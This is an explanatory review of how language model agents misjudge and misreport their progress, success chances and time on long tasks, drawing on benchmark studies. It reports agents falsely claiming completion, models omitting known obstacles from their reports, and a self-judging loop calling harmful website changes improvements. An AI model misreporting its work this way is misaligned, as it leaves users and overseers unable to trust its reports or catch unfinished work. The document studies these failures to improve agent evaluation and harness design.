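# Self-monitoring failures of language model agents on long tasks

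## What it means for an agent to monitor itself

A language model agent is a language model that works in a loop, acting through tools, reading the results and acting again, sometimes for hours or days with nobody watching. Over a run that long, the agent needs to keep track of how the work is going and respond sensibly, such as by fixing a mistake, stopping, or asking a person for help. Self-monitoring is a common name for these abilities. Agents often mistake half-finished work for finished work, miss their own errors, quit early, or carry on when further work is pointless. Different defects can cause the same bad result, because an agent may not know that something is wrong, may know and not act, or may know and not say so.

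*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a simple case from τ²-bench, a public benchmark that tests agents on customer support for telecom and retail companies. The agent ran on either GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.5, both OpenAI models, with no simulated customer. The task required an "excellent" connection speed, which the benchmark defines as at least 200 Mbps, but the measured speed was 27.5 Mbps. The agent called `done()`, which the software around it treated as a signal to stop, and the run ended with the goal unmet.

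### Agents, harnesses and long tasks

The harness, the software around the model, supplies the tools and context, records the steps and enforces limits on time or spending. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, also counts the memory store and retry logic as parts of the harness. It reports that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can finish more than the model does. So an agent's failure may be partly a failure of its harness. In the telecom run, the harness could have compared the speed with the requirement before it let the run end. But someone must write such a check for each task, and thirteen of the seventeen agent frameworks that Wang and colleagues surveyed normally rely on some signal from the model instead.

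A trajectory is the full record of a run, including its actions, tool outputs and messages. Researchers compare the agent's claims with the trajectory and the final state of the environment. A false success occurs when the agent claims to have completed the task but the environment shows otherwise, as in the 27.5 Mbps case.

A long-horizon task needs many dependent steps, often hundreds. Chen and colleagues insist that this is a property of the task, separate from how much text the model can attend to at once. The distinction matters for self-monitoring because a harness can run a long task in a short context by summarising or discarding earlier steps, and the agent then judges its progress from the summary. If the summary leaves out a failed test, nothing in the agent's context shows that the test failed. Researchers also measure a task's length by the time a skilled person would need for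 it, which is the unit in OpenAI's figures below.

An open-ended task has no automatic check for whether the result is good enough or the work is finished. Chen and colleagues define a task as a desired end state plus a checkable criterion for completion, which excludes open-ended work. "Raise the speed to 200 Mbps" has such a criterion, but "Find out something new about why this training method works" doesn't, and neither does most of what people call research.

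Researchers can score an agent's estimate of its own work only if they know how well the agent actually did, which is easiest to determine when an automatic check exists. The failures they can measure best therefore come from tasks where self-assessment matters least, because the harness could have run the check itself.

### Monitoring, control and reporting

In 1990 the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens described metacognition, roughly thinking about one's own thinking, as an exchange between two levels. The lower level does the remembering or problem solving. Monitoring carries information about that work to the upper level, and control carries instructions back down. A student learning a list of foreign words is monitoring when she senses that she hasn't memorized the last five, and exercising control when she goes back over them. Monitoring can succeed even when control fails,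 as when she notices the gap but stops studying anyway.

In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction between monitoring and control to language models. Monitoring covers judgements of uncertainty, performance or progress, while control covers planning, choice of strategy and shifts of effort. They find no agreement on what "metacognition" means for a language model, and note that many papers use the word only for a model revising its own output. The narrower terms "monitoring" and "control" are therefore safer to use.

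An agent that works alone also needs a third function, reporting, which means stating its self-assessment truthfully to others. In a psychology laboratory, a subject's report mostly gives the experimenter a way to study the monitoring. But a person uses an agent's report to decide whether to use the work, and a harness may use it to decide whether the run continues.

An example from Wang and colleagues shows how these can differ. A user asks an agent to move a meeting to Friday at 14:00 and then notify the participants. The agent has moved the meeting, but the notices have not gone out.

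Suppose an agent reschedules a meeting and only its monitoring fails. It wrongly assumes that the calendar tool sends notices automatically, so it concludes that the task is complete and stops, though nobody has been told the new time. Stopping would be right if the assumption were true. The agent also reports that the task is complete, which is truthful in that it matches what the agent mistakenly believes.

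In a control failure, the agent's estimate and report are both correct, but the agent does not act on them. For example, it reports "meeting moved, notices still to send" and then ends the run, although it has a tool for sending notices and nothing prevents it from using the tool.

In a reporting failure, the agent has the right estimate and is about to send the notices, but it reports its status to the harness as "completed". A harness that relies on the status will close the run before the notices go out. The status can also be missing or too badly formatted for the harness to read. Wang and colleagues count these cases separately from wrong statuses.

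The participants are equally uninformed in all of these versions, so the outcome alone doesn't identify the fault. But better information about the calendar tool would help only in the first version. The telecom run is ambiguous in the same way. The agent stopped and reported completion with a single call to `done()`. It may have judged 27.5 Mbps good enough, never compared it with the target, or known it fell short and stopped anyway.

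Researchers can't observe monitoring directly, so they infer it from what an agent does and reports, ideally by asking in more than one way. For example, when three models had left out a required progress report, Wang and colleagues asked them separately which stage the task was at, and the models chose the correct stage 98% of the time. The models seem to have tracked the stage and failed only to report it. But the correct answer was the same every time (the task still needed information from the user), so the test doesn't show that the models could tell one stage from another.

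OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were both more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. If the agent knew of the obstacle, better monitoring would not have prevented the omission.

### What an agent can be wrong about

An agent can assess its progress, the correctness of its work so far, its chance of success, or the time and money it has left. People don't separate these when they say "it's going well", but an agent can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

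Suppose an agent is moving a company's database to a new server and has copied nine of the ten tables. By that count, it is 90% done. Comparing the records would show whether the copies are also correct. If the tenth table needs a password that the agent can't get, the chance of success is close to zero, even if all nine copies are perfect.

Monitoring a budget means knowing how much the agent has used and how much more it will need to finish the task. The harness can supply the first number, but the second is a forecast, and a record of past use doesn't help much with it.

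Liu and colleagues distinguish judgements that a system makes before, during and after a task. Before starting, an agent has no work to judge, so it can only forecast its chance of success and the time and money the whole task will take. Once it has finished, the only question left is whether the work is correct, which is then the same as whether the agent succeeded.

None of these is a self-model, which is a system's representation of itself, including its abilities and limits. The nearest term in Liu and colleagues' survey is metacognitive knowledge. "I often get dates wrong when time zones are involved" belongs to a self-model, while "This date is wrong" is a judgement about the work. The two can support each other, since an agent that represents its weakness with time zones has a reason to check the date twice. But an agent could have caught the telecom error without a self-model, by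 comparing 27.5 with 200. Even a good forecast of success needn't involve one, since a spreadsheet can calculate a 50% failure rate from a log of the agent's past database moves.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's numerical estimates of its chance of success can be good or bad in two separate ways, calibration and discrimination. The estimates are well calibrated if they match actual success rates, so that the agent succeeds at about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. They discriminate well if the agent gives higher probabilities to the tasks it completes successfully than to the tasks it fails.

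The table holds ten invented predictions by one agent, each made before it tried the task.

| Task | Stated chance of success | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | success |
| 2 | 96% | success |
| 3 | 95% | success |
| 4 | 93% | success |
| 5 | 90% | failure |
| 6 | 88% | failure |
| 7 | 85% | failure |
| 8 | 80% | failure |
| 9 | 75% | failure |
| 10 | 70% | failure |

The agent ranks the tasks perfectly. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"), which is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher number, with a tie counting as half. Pairing every success with every failure gives 4 × 6 = 24 pairs here. The success had the higher number in all 24, so the agent's AUROC is 1.

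It is also overconfident. Its average predicted chance of success is 87%, but only 40% of the tasks succeeded. The error is worst for the five tasks with predictions below 90%. Those predictions average about 80%, and all five tasks failed.

A second agent states 40% for all ten tasks. Its predictions match the overall success rate exactly, so it is well calibrated on this set. All 24 pairs are ties, which makes its AUROC 0.5, the same as guessing. Its owner can expect about four successes but can't tell which four tasks they will be. The Brier score, a common measure that averages the squared gap between prediction and outcome, is 0.40 for the first agent and 0.24 for the second. Lower is better, so the second agent scores better even though its predictions don't distinguish one task from another.

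The first agent may still be more useful in practice. If it asked a person for help whenever its predicted chance of success fell below 50%, it would never ask, and all six failures would go uncaught. With a threshold of 92%, it would ask for help on exactly those six tasks. Someone with a record of past runs can find such a threshold, or rescale the predictions, if new tasks resemble the old ones. Rescaling won't help the second agent, because its predictions don't distinguish between tasks.

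Comparing models of different ability takes more care, because how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones also depends on how good the model is at the task. Liu and colleagues describe a correction from psychology, the M-ratio, which divides a measure of this separation by a measure of task ability.

### How capable the agents are now

Agents have become useful despite poor self-monitoring. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, announced that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one human intervention.

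The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that, between March and October 2026, agents' rate of success without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. Success varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for the systems that serve models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la...* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that some of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers chose to hand over.

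An intervention does not always mean that the agent failed to monitor itself. A researcher may step in to correct an error the agent missed, to answer a question the agent rightly asked, or because the plan has changed. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives more telling evidence, reporting that apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct. People also have less and less time to look for such mistakes. By October each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, according to Infobae, and nobody reads that many trajectories closely.

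The September success rates come from an AI classifier, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Open-ended work is probably over-represented among the excluded tasks.

A newer model can also look better calibrated simply because it succeeds more often. An agent that stated a 50% chance of success on every two-to-four-hour task would have been overconfident by 27 points in March and by only 4 in October, even though it had become no better at judging its own work.

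Failures like the telecom run suggest, but do not prove, that an agent must assess its own work accurately to do well on open-ended tasks. These tasks have no check that determines when the work is good enough, so the agent must judge that itself, and agents judge their own work badly. An agent that did good open-ended work while misjudging it, or while something else did the judging, would be evidence against the claim.

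## Judging how much of the task is done

A progress estimate is an agent's judgement of how much of a task it has finished. It differs from a forecast of success, because the agent moving the database could be right that it was 90% done and still be unable to finish.

Progress is hard to score because few tasks have a true percentage complete. Suppose an agent has repaired two of four faults on a phone line. If those two took a minute each and the third takes an hour, the agent is halfway through the faults but has barely started in terms of time. Bishop and colleagues (2024), whose work Wang and colleagues review, relied on human annotators, by whose standard an agent operating app screens judged its progress correctly 87.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues instead use broad stages that a computer can check against the state of the environment, and they report much worse results.

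### Reporting the stage of a support task

Wang and colleagues added one instruction to the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, requiring the agent to end every message to the simulated customer with one of four tags. The tags, paraphrased here, were "needs information" while the agent was gathering facts, "ready" when it was about to act but had changed nothing, "under way" once something had changed but the task was unfinished, and "completed" when nothing remained to be done.

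Before looking at the agent's tag, they found the true stage by replaying the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and checking the resulting state. They counted a task as completed once the benchmark's own conditions held, and in twenty tasks the agent also had to have transferred the customer to a human. The first two stages look the same in the environment because nothing has changed yet, so they accepted either tag there.

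Eleven models ran the full set of tasks. Four of them mostly ignored the instruction, tagging at most 10.1% of their messages. The other seven tagged at least 93.2%, and the table shows what share of their tags were correct at each true stage.

| Model | Before acting | Under way | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (wrapping removed) | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
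| GPT-6 Astra (wrapping removed) | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.5% | about 16% | 84.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 96.4% | about 54% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

GPT-6 Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, a format for structured data, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrapped about a third of its replies. The strict parser couldn't read tags inside JSON, so it scored Astra at 0% for all three stages, even though Astra got the middle stage right every time. A harness with the same parser would have got nothing usable from Astra.

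Older models misjudge their progress in the middle of the task, while several newer ones misjudge it at the end. Claude Opus 5 fits the newer pattern. On the 106 of 114 tasks for which Wang and colleagues scored it, it got 94.7% while the task was under way and 63.6% at completion. Longer reasoning doesn't explain Astra's perfect score in the middle of the task, because the model ran at the lowest effort setting and produced reasoning tokens on only 1% of calls. The results don't cover the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

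Most wrong tags understate progress. Among the five models that did worst in the middle of the task, 82–90% of the readable wrong tags at that point named an earlier stage, and the other 10–18% declared the task completed. At the end of the task, every wrong tag from GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 understated progress. Overstatement is less common but probably more harmful, since a harness that acts on it will close an unfinished run, while an understatement usually adds some steps.

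### What a wrong or missing tag shows

GPT-5.5's wrong mid-task tags don't prove that it loses track of its work soon after starting. If it has fixed one of three faults and is asking the customer about the second, the correct tag is "under way", but "needs information" is a fair description of what it is doing at that moment. Wang and colleagues found that the trajectories in which every mid-task tag was wrong were concentrated in picture-messaging tasks with several faults. They made up 41 of 48 trajectories on those tasks, against 6 of 16 on the simpler service tasks. GPT-5.5 may have been tagging the current fault instead of the whole task, or it may have got lost more often on complicated tasks. The benchmark results fit either explanation. In at least one case, GPT-5.5 wrongly tagged both mid-task messages "ready" and still completed the repair.

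Astra seems to apply a stricter standard of completion than the benchmark does, in which a transfer isn't a solution and a repair isn't finished until the customer says the phone works. That would make ignorance an even less likely explanation for its 48.1% accuracy at completion. Of the 135 messages Astra sent after the task was complete, 18 followed a transfer to a human, and another 42 came before the customer had said anything that sounded like confirmation. Astra tagged none of these 60 messages "completed", but it correctly tagged 65 of the remaining 75. This evidence is only suggestive, because Wang and colleagues detected confirmation with a list of keywords.

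They also built a scripted test, StageIF, to separate wrong judgements from missing reports. It has twelve scenarios about scheduling and customer support. The history before each test point, including the agent's own messages, is fixed text, and the correct answer is set before the model replies. Each scenario has five test points. Four require a report, one for each stage, and at the fifth the agent should call a tool and report nothing. A model can get a report wrong by calling a tool when it should speak, leaving the report out, garbling it or naming the wrong stage.

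The main test covered seven models: GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1, two versions of DeepSeek V4 and three Qwen models. Six of them reported their progress correctly much less often before the end of the task than at the end. The gap was largest for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which reported correctly 97.9% of the time when the task was finished and 2.9% of the time when one of two steps was done. Models usually failed by leaving out the report or going straight on to the next tool call. Across the seven, they named the wrong stage in 13.6% of replies after the first step and in under 2% at the other points.

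When Wang and colleagues wrote the true stage into the context, the models' reports hardly improved. For the six models with a clear gap between the middle and the end, even the upper confidence limit on the improvement was at most a sixth of the gap. A reminder to report, placed at the end of the prompt, cut omissions from 25.4% to 16.6% at the two points where there was a next action to take, but tool calls in place of reports stayed at about half of all replies. Most failures on StageIF therefore concern reporting or following a format rather than knowing the stage, and better monitoring wouldn't remove them. This conclusion doesn't extend to τ²-bench, where GPT-4.1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 nearly always supplied a well-formed tag with the wrong stage in it.

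Wrong reports are also harder to repair than missing ones. A direct question recovered 98% of the omitted reports, as described in the previous section. But in all 820 cases where one of six models had already tagged an unfinished task as completed, the model answered "completed" again when asked the same kind of question. Deleting the earlier tag from the history raised the share of correct answers to at most 0.6%. The models either misjudged the task or meant something else by "completed", rather than making a formatting slip.

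Some evidence supports the second explanation. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave nine models a task with its first step done and its second pending. When the models had the tool for the second step, they falsely reported completion 6.2% of the time. When the tool was removed and a note said that another system would handle the step, that rate rose to 64.4%. The models may have taken "completed" to mean that nothing remained for them to do, which was true even though the second step was still pending. In a follow-up with eight models, removing the tool and reassigning the step each raised the rate of false completion on its own.

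The damage such reports do depends on the harness. Wang and colleagues ran eight models on the scripted tasks under different stopping rules. Under one harness, which ended the run if a reply had no readable tag or if the tag said "completed", the agents finished 40.8% of tasks. Missing or unreadable tags ended 22.7% of those runs, while false claims of completion ended only 1.6%. Under a second harness, which ignored tags and handed control to the user whenever the agent replied without calling a tool, they finished 53.8%. The stopping rule may not account for the whole difference, because agents under the first harness also had to follow the reporting instructions.

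A third harness checked the environment directly and, if work remained, sent the agent a message to continue. The message also allowed the agent to fill in missing details with default values. Success rose to 81.1% with this permission but was only 40.8% without it, no better than with the harness that relied on the tags.

### When a loop mistakes stagnation for progress

A support task has a definite end, so its stages have definite meanings. A task such as getting more people to sign up for a website has no final stage, and progress means that each change improves the site. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, gave an agent this task with simulated visitors. The agent edited the page and the signup steps in repeated cycles, and a separate program that the agent could not access counted the signups.

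In one run, the loop accepted or rejected each change based only on whether the agent said it was an improvement. The site's signups started at 33 and rose to 47 after the agent removed two unnecessary steps, to 95 after it rewrote the landing page with a clear button, and to 104 after it dropped a verification step. They then fell to 98 after it added social proof above the button, to 97 after it added an email box, and to 91 after it added a customer testimonial. The agent reported all six changes as improvements, though the last three reduced signups.

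The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, across three ways of judging the changes, but 56% of the changes had no effect or did harm. When the agent's own verdict decided, the site's signups fell from an average peak of 95 to 76.7 by the end.

The 56% is less damning given that the agent had to predict how visitors would react to an edit before anyone had seen it. People who run websites are also bad at this. Park and Choi cite reports from real online experiments that around two-thirds of ideas experts found plausible failed to help or did harm. The agent's mistake was being too certain, when it should sometimes have said that it couldn't tell. This was partly a result of the set-up, because the self-judging loop accepted any cycle in which the agent edited files and gave a reason, so the agent had little reason to doubt its judgments.

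A second task is better evidence of misjudged progress. The page had to meet five visible requirements, such as having a form and between 40 and 80 words of text, so the agent could have checked whether it was finished. The agent met the requirements but kept editing, and half of the changes that the self-judging loop accepted added nothing. A separate, stronger model judging the changes made no such mistakes on this task, but 44% of the changes it accepted on the signup task did harm.

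Park and Choi used one agent model, which they don't name, and three runs per condition. Their simulator fixed in advance how much each feature of a page helped or hurt. The direction of the result is believable, but the percentages are specific to this simulator.

In one real service, an agent ran in a loop for about six weeks and 61 cycles. The loop accepted all 57 cycles that it evaluated, while visits, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero. It eventually detected the stagnation but carried on, which was a failure of control rather than of monitoring. A cycle counted as successful if it produced new analysis, and an analysis of why nothing was happening met that rule. The operators then made outcomes the test of success and had a separate process check them. The next cycles turned from analysis to shipping changes, though a single anonymous case can't show that the new rule was the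 cause.

### Elapsed time and task duration

People often measure progress by the clock. Ten minutes into a twenty-minute job is halfway, if both numbers are right. A language model has no internal clock, so it must get the elapsed time from its context, and its estimate of the total time is a guess about its own speed.

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-4o and two small open models on 68 short tasks. Before starting, GPT-5 typically overestimated its time by a factor of 6.1 and GPT-4o by 3.6. Both gave durations that would suit a person for work that took them seconds. GPT-5 also correctly picked the slower of two tasks in only 2 of 11 pairs where the harder-looking task was quicker. The sample is small and Garikaparthi chose the pairs to be misleading, but the score suggests that the model judged time by apparent difficulty. Even after finishing, GPT-4o estimated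 42 seconds for tasks that had taken about 8, and in a multi-step test it reported "30 seconds" for runs that had lasted ten minutes.

Newer models do better when they have help. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on 222 tasks, from exam questions to research projects lasting many hours. They asked each agent to forecast how long it would take, then let it work in a separate session until it chose to stop. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three, but the median run took 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol, and was usually too long.

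A forecast can be too high on average and still follow the length of the task. To separate these, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted the line

log(forecast) = α + β · log(actual time).

β measures how closely forecasts scale with the time tasks actually take. When β is 1, a task that takes twice as long gets a forecast twice as long, and when it is 0, every task gets the same forecast. In an early study on rebuilding programs from their compiled versions, β was 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.19 for GPT-5.5. Both forecast about an hour and a half regardless of the program. Opus looked well calibrated, averaging a forecast of 99 minutes against an actual 85, but only because its runs happened to last about that long. GPT-5.5 made similar forecasts but finished in 17.5 minutes on average. On the larger set of tasks, β was 0.89 for Fable and Sol and 1.12 for Astra. Some of that gain may come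 from the greater variety of tasks, since it is easier to tell an exam question from a research project than one program from another.

An agent's estimate of elapsed time depends almost entirely on the evidence of time it can read. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long each of 23 finished runs had lasted. With the session intact, Sol's typical error was a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other traces of time, Sol's error rose to 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's reached about 2.6. Most of the increase for Sol and Astra came from short exam questions. Without those questions, all three models stayed within a factor of two even with the traces removed. So an agent in an ordinary harness can usually work out how long it has been running, because logs and file dates contain clock readings.

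An agent can keep to a schedule well without being able to predict how much time it needs. In the main experiment, the researchers told the agents to work for a set period, anywhere from a minute to 60 hours. Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, Sol 39% and Fable 4%. When asked to work sixteen times longer on the same task, Astra worked about twelve times longer and Fable less than twice as long. Swapping Fable's and Astra's harnesses changed these results only a little. Yet Astra's own forecasts of how much time it needed were off by a factor of 2.9.

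Given 75 seconds to answer a chemistry question, Fable thought for ten minutes before first checking a clock, said it would pace itself, and answered at the fifteen-minute mark. An agent that stops on time has not necessarily been working until then. The researchers read 49 of Astra's on-time runs on agentic tasks. Near the end, Astra was still improving the result or running a necessary job in 11 of them and re-checking old work in 24. In the other 14, it had apparently finished and then slept until the time was up.

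In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite bias. At each step, they asked five frontier agents to give upper and lower bounds on the budget they still needed, and to warn if they were unlikely to finish. The agents were too optimistic and kept using up their budget on tasks they were unlikely to complete. Stronger agents were only somewhat better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35 between ability and budget awareness.

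The two results are compatible. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko timed each agent until it stopped, whether or not it had succeeded. An agent that predicts fifteen minutes and gives up after six therefore counts as having overestimated, even though finishing the job may take fifteen. Lin and colleagues asked agents what it would take to finish, so an agent that misses the signs of a dead end will guess too low.

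## Predicting whether the work will succeed

An agent's chance of success, unlike its progress, depends on what it has seen so far. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define it as

P(success | I),

the probability that an agent built on a particular model completes a particular task, given the information I. Before the work starts, I contains the task description and perhaps the files. Partway through it also contains the trajectory so far, and at the end it contains the finished work.

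### Why the timing of an estimate matters

Once the work is under way, an agent should be able to tell a good attempt at the task from a bad one, as well as judge how hard the task is. For example, an agent might know that database migrations usually go wrong but not notice that the current one has. At the end, it may also be able to test the result.

Calibration can also change during a run while the agent's estimates stay the same. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and succeeds at 60, with 50 of those successes coming within the first twenty steps. Of the 50 runs still going at step twenty, only 10, or 20%, will succeed. If the agent states 60% throughout, it is calibrated at the start but overconfident by 40 points at step twenty. For this reason, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) requires calibration at each checkpoint separately, counting only the runs that get that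 far.

An estimate made in the middle of a run can also look informative just because it tracks how long the run has lasted, since failing runs tend to last longer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) tested agents in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. Over whole runs, a formula that lowered the estimated chance of success at every step separated successes from failures at least as well as the agents' stated confidence did. Over the first three steps, the same formula was no better than chance.

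An agent can judge each step accurately and still misjudge whether the whole task will succeed. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time.

### Forecasts and contracts on short coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran three experiments on models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, the newest of which were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first, the models forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks and attempted the tasks separately. The prompt included a warning that failing after a positive forecast would have serious consequences, but every model overestimated its success rate. Most still did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Larger and newer models were generally no better at this,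 except in the Claude family, where more capable models were less overconfident and seemed better at predicting which tasks they would solve.

Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' hidden reasoning in this experiment because a reasoning model can solve a short task before answering a question about it. The results may not apply to models that can think before they forecast.

The second experiment offered each model nine contracts in a row. Each contract covered one coding task, paying $1 for a correct solution and costing $1 for a wrong one. The model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it did the task and was told the result, which stayed in its context for the next offer. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. They ran 512 sequences, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

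If a model accepts a share *a* of the solvable contracts and a share *b* of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract, in dollars, is

½*a* − ½*b*.

A model that accepts every contract earns nothing on average, as does a model that declines every contract. A model with perfect foresight earns 50 cents per contract, and one that accepts 80% of the solvable contracts and 40% of the unsolvable ones earns 20 cents. So a model that accepts everything makes no use of whatever ability it has to tell the tasks apart, and it can earn more just by being more selective.

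Most of the gains came from accepting fewer contracts. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptances to about half, and its profits rose although its AUROC did not improve. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 gained the most from experience. GPT-4.1 hardly changed the share of contracts it accepted and roughly broke even, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. No model lowered its average forecast to the true success rate of 50%, even though they were told in the prompt that a failed contract was a sign of overconfidence.

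The models' forecasts were more at fault than their decisions. Barkan and colleagues checked whether each model accepted contracts above some level of confidence and declined those below it, allowing the level to vary with the model's earnings so far. The models did so almost every time. They were also risk-averse, requiring more than a 50% chance of success before accepting, even though any chance above 50% was profitable on average under the contracts' terms. This helps explain why a small loss of confidence could sharply reduce the number of contracts accepted. For example, a model that requires an 80% chance would decline a contract it would otherwise have accepted if its forecast fell from 85% to 75%.

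Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational, given their inflated estimates. That is a weaker result than it sounds. They work out a utility function u, which gives the value to the model of having earned w dollars, from the confidence level p at which the model is indifferent between accepting and declining:

p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w).

Each further dollar is therefore worth (1 − p)/p times as much as the one before. This ratio is positive for any p between 0 and 1, so the calculation always describes a model that prefers more money to less. The informative result is that the models acted consistently on the forecasts they stated. This consistency was fairly easy to achieve, because the model gave its forecast and its decision in the same reply, with the forecast first. Still, a model that loses money by acting on its own forecast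 has a monitoring problem, which better control would not fix.

### Forecasts after every tool call

For the third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes a reported problem in a real software project. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the agents got to know the task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models showed significantly better discrimination at the end than after the first tool call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

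The Sonnet models got better early in a run at telling tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, then became worse at it than when they started. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail, until late in a run they were confident about both. Several of them improved again when prompted to reflect on the answer they had submitted, so they still had some of the information needed to tell the two apart.

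### Forecasts by a separate copy of the model

Kaddour and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. Each estimate was made by a separate instance of the model that did the work. This instance could read the project's files but couldn't run any tests. The design holds the model's ability fixed while the information changes. It also means the study measures how well a model judges another copy's work without that copy's context or its chance to try things out.

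| Model | Actual success | Forecast before | Forecast at 75% of the run | Forecast after | After, with bug-finding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Barkan and colleagues' contracts show what such errors could cost. A contract that pays $1 for success and costs $1 for failure has an expected value of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars, where p is the chance of success. GPT-5.2-Codex put its chance at 73%, but its true chance was 35%. Over 100 contracts, an agent with those figures would expect to make $46 but would lose $30. If it had known only its true average success rate, it would have declined every contract and earned nothing. To earn the $35 on offer, it would have had to know which 35 tasks it could do.

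The forecasts did little to distinguish patches that would succeed from those that would fail. For finished patches, the AUROC was 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude, where 0.5 is chance. Forecasts made before the work began did slightly better, at 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64, although the copy of the model making them had seen less. One explanation is that a plausible patch raises the model's confidence even when the patch is wrong. For a task that involved adding a dark-mode option to a web browser, the initial forecast was a 45% chance of success, because the agent might not know the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the browser's underlying code. After the copy saw a tidy patch, it raised the forecast to 82%, but the patch failed.

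But the confidence intervals are very wide. Claude's AUROC could plausibly be from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, the study can't establish that seeing less improves the predictions. The overconfidence finding is much safer, because gaps of 34 to 55 points between predicted and actual success rates are too large to be explained by which 100 tasks Kaddour and colleagues happened to sample.

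Confidence fell during the work, but the drop did little to distinguish successful runs from failing ones. Claude's average forecast dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, below its actual success rate. For all three models, the averages for successful and failing runs stayed within five points of each other. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points in successful runs and 38 in failing ones. A harness that stopped runs when Claude's confidence fell would therefore have stopped successful runs at least as readily as failing ones. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

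Barkan and colleagues saw the opposite drift in the Sonnet models. The two studies used different models and benchmarks, but the difference in what they asked may matter more. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent about its own attempt, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a fresh copy to look for things such as signs of confusion, which appear in any long trajectory, even a successful one.

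### Asking for bugs first

Kaddour and colleagues also prompted the separate copy to search for bugs in the finished patch before giving a forecast. One patch, a one-line fix to a library catalogue, failed. With the ordinary prompt, the copy had given it an 85% chance of success. With the bug-finding prompt, the copy found that another part of the program would discard the new field, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

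The new prompt lowered average forecasts by up to 15 points and improved calibration. Kaddour and colleagues measured calibration by sorting forecasts into bands and averaging the gap between forecast and success rate across them. This measure, the expected calibration error, fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The cost of each review rose from 23 to 52 cents.

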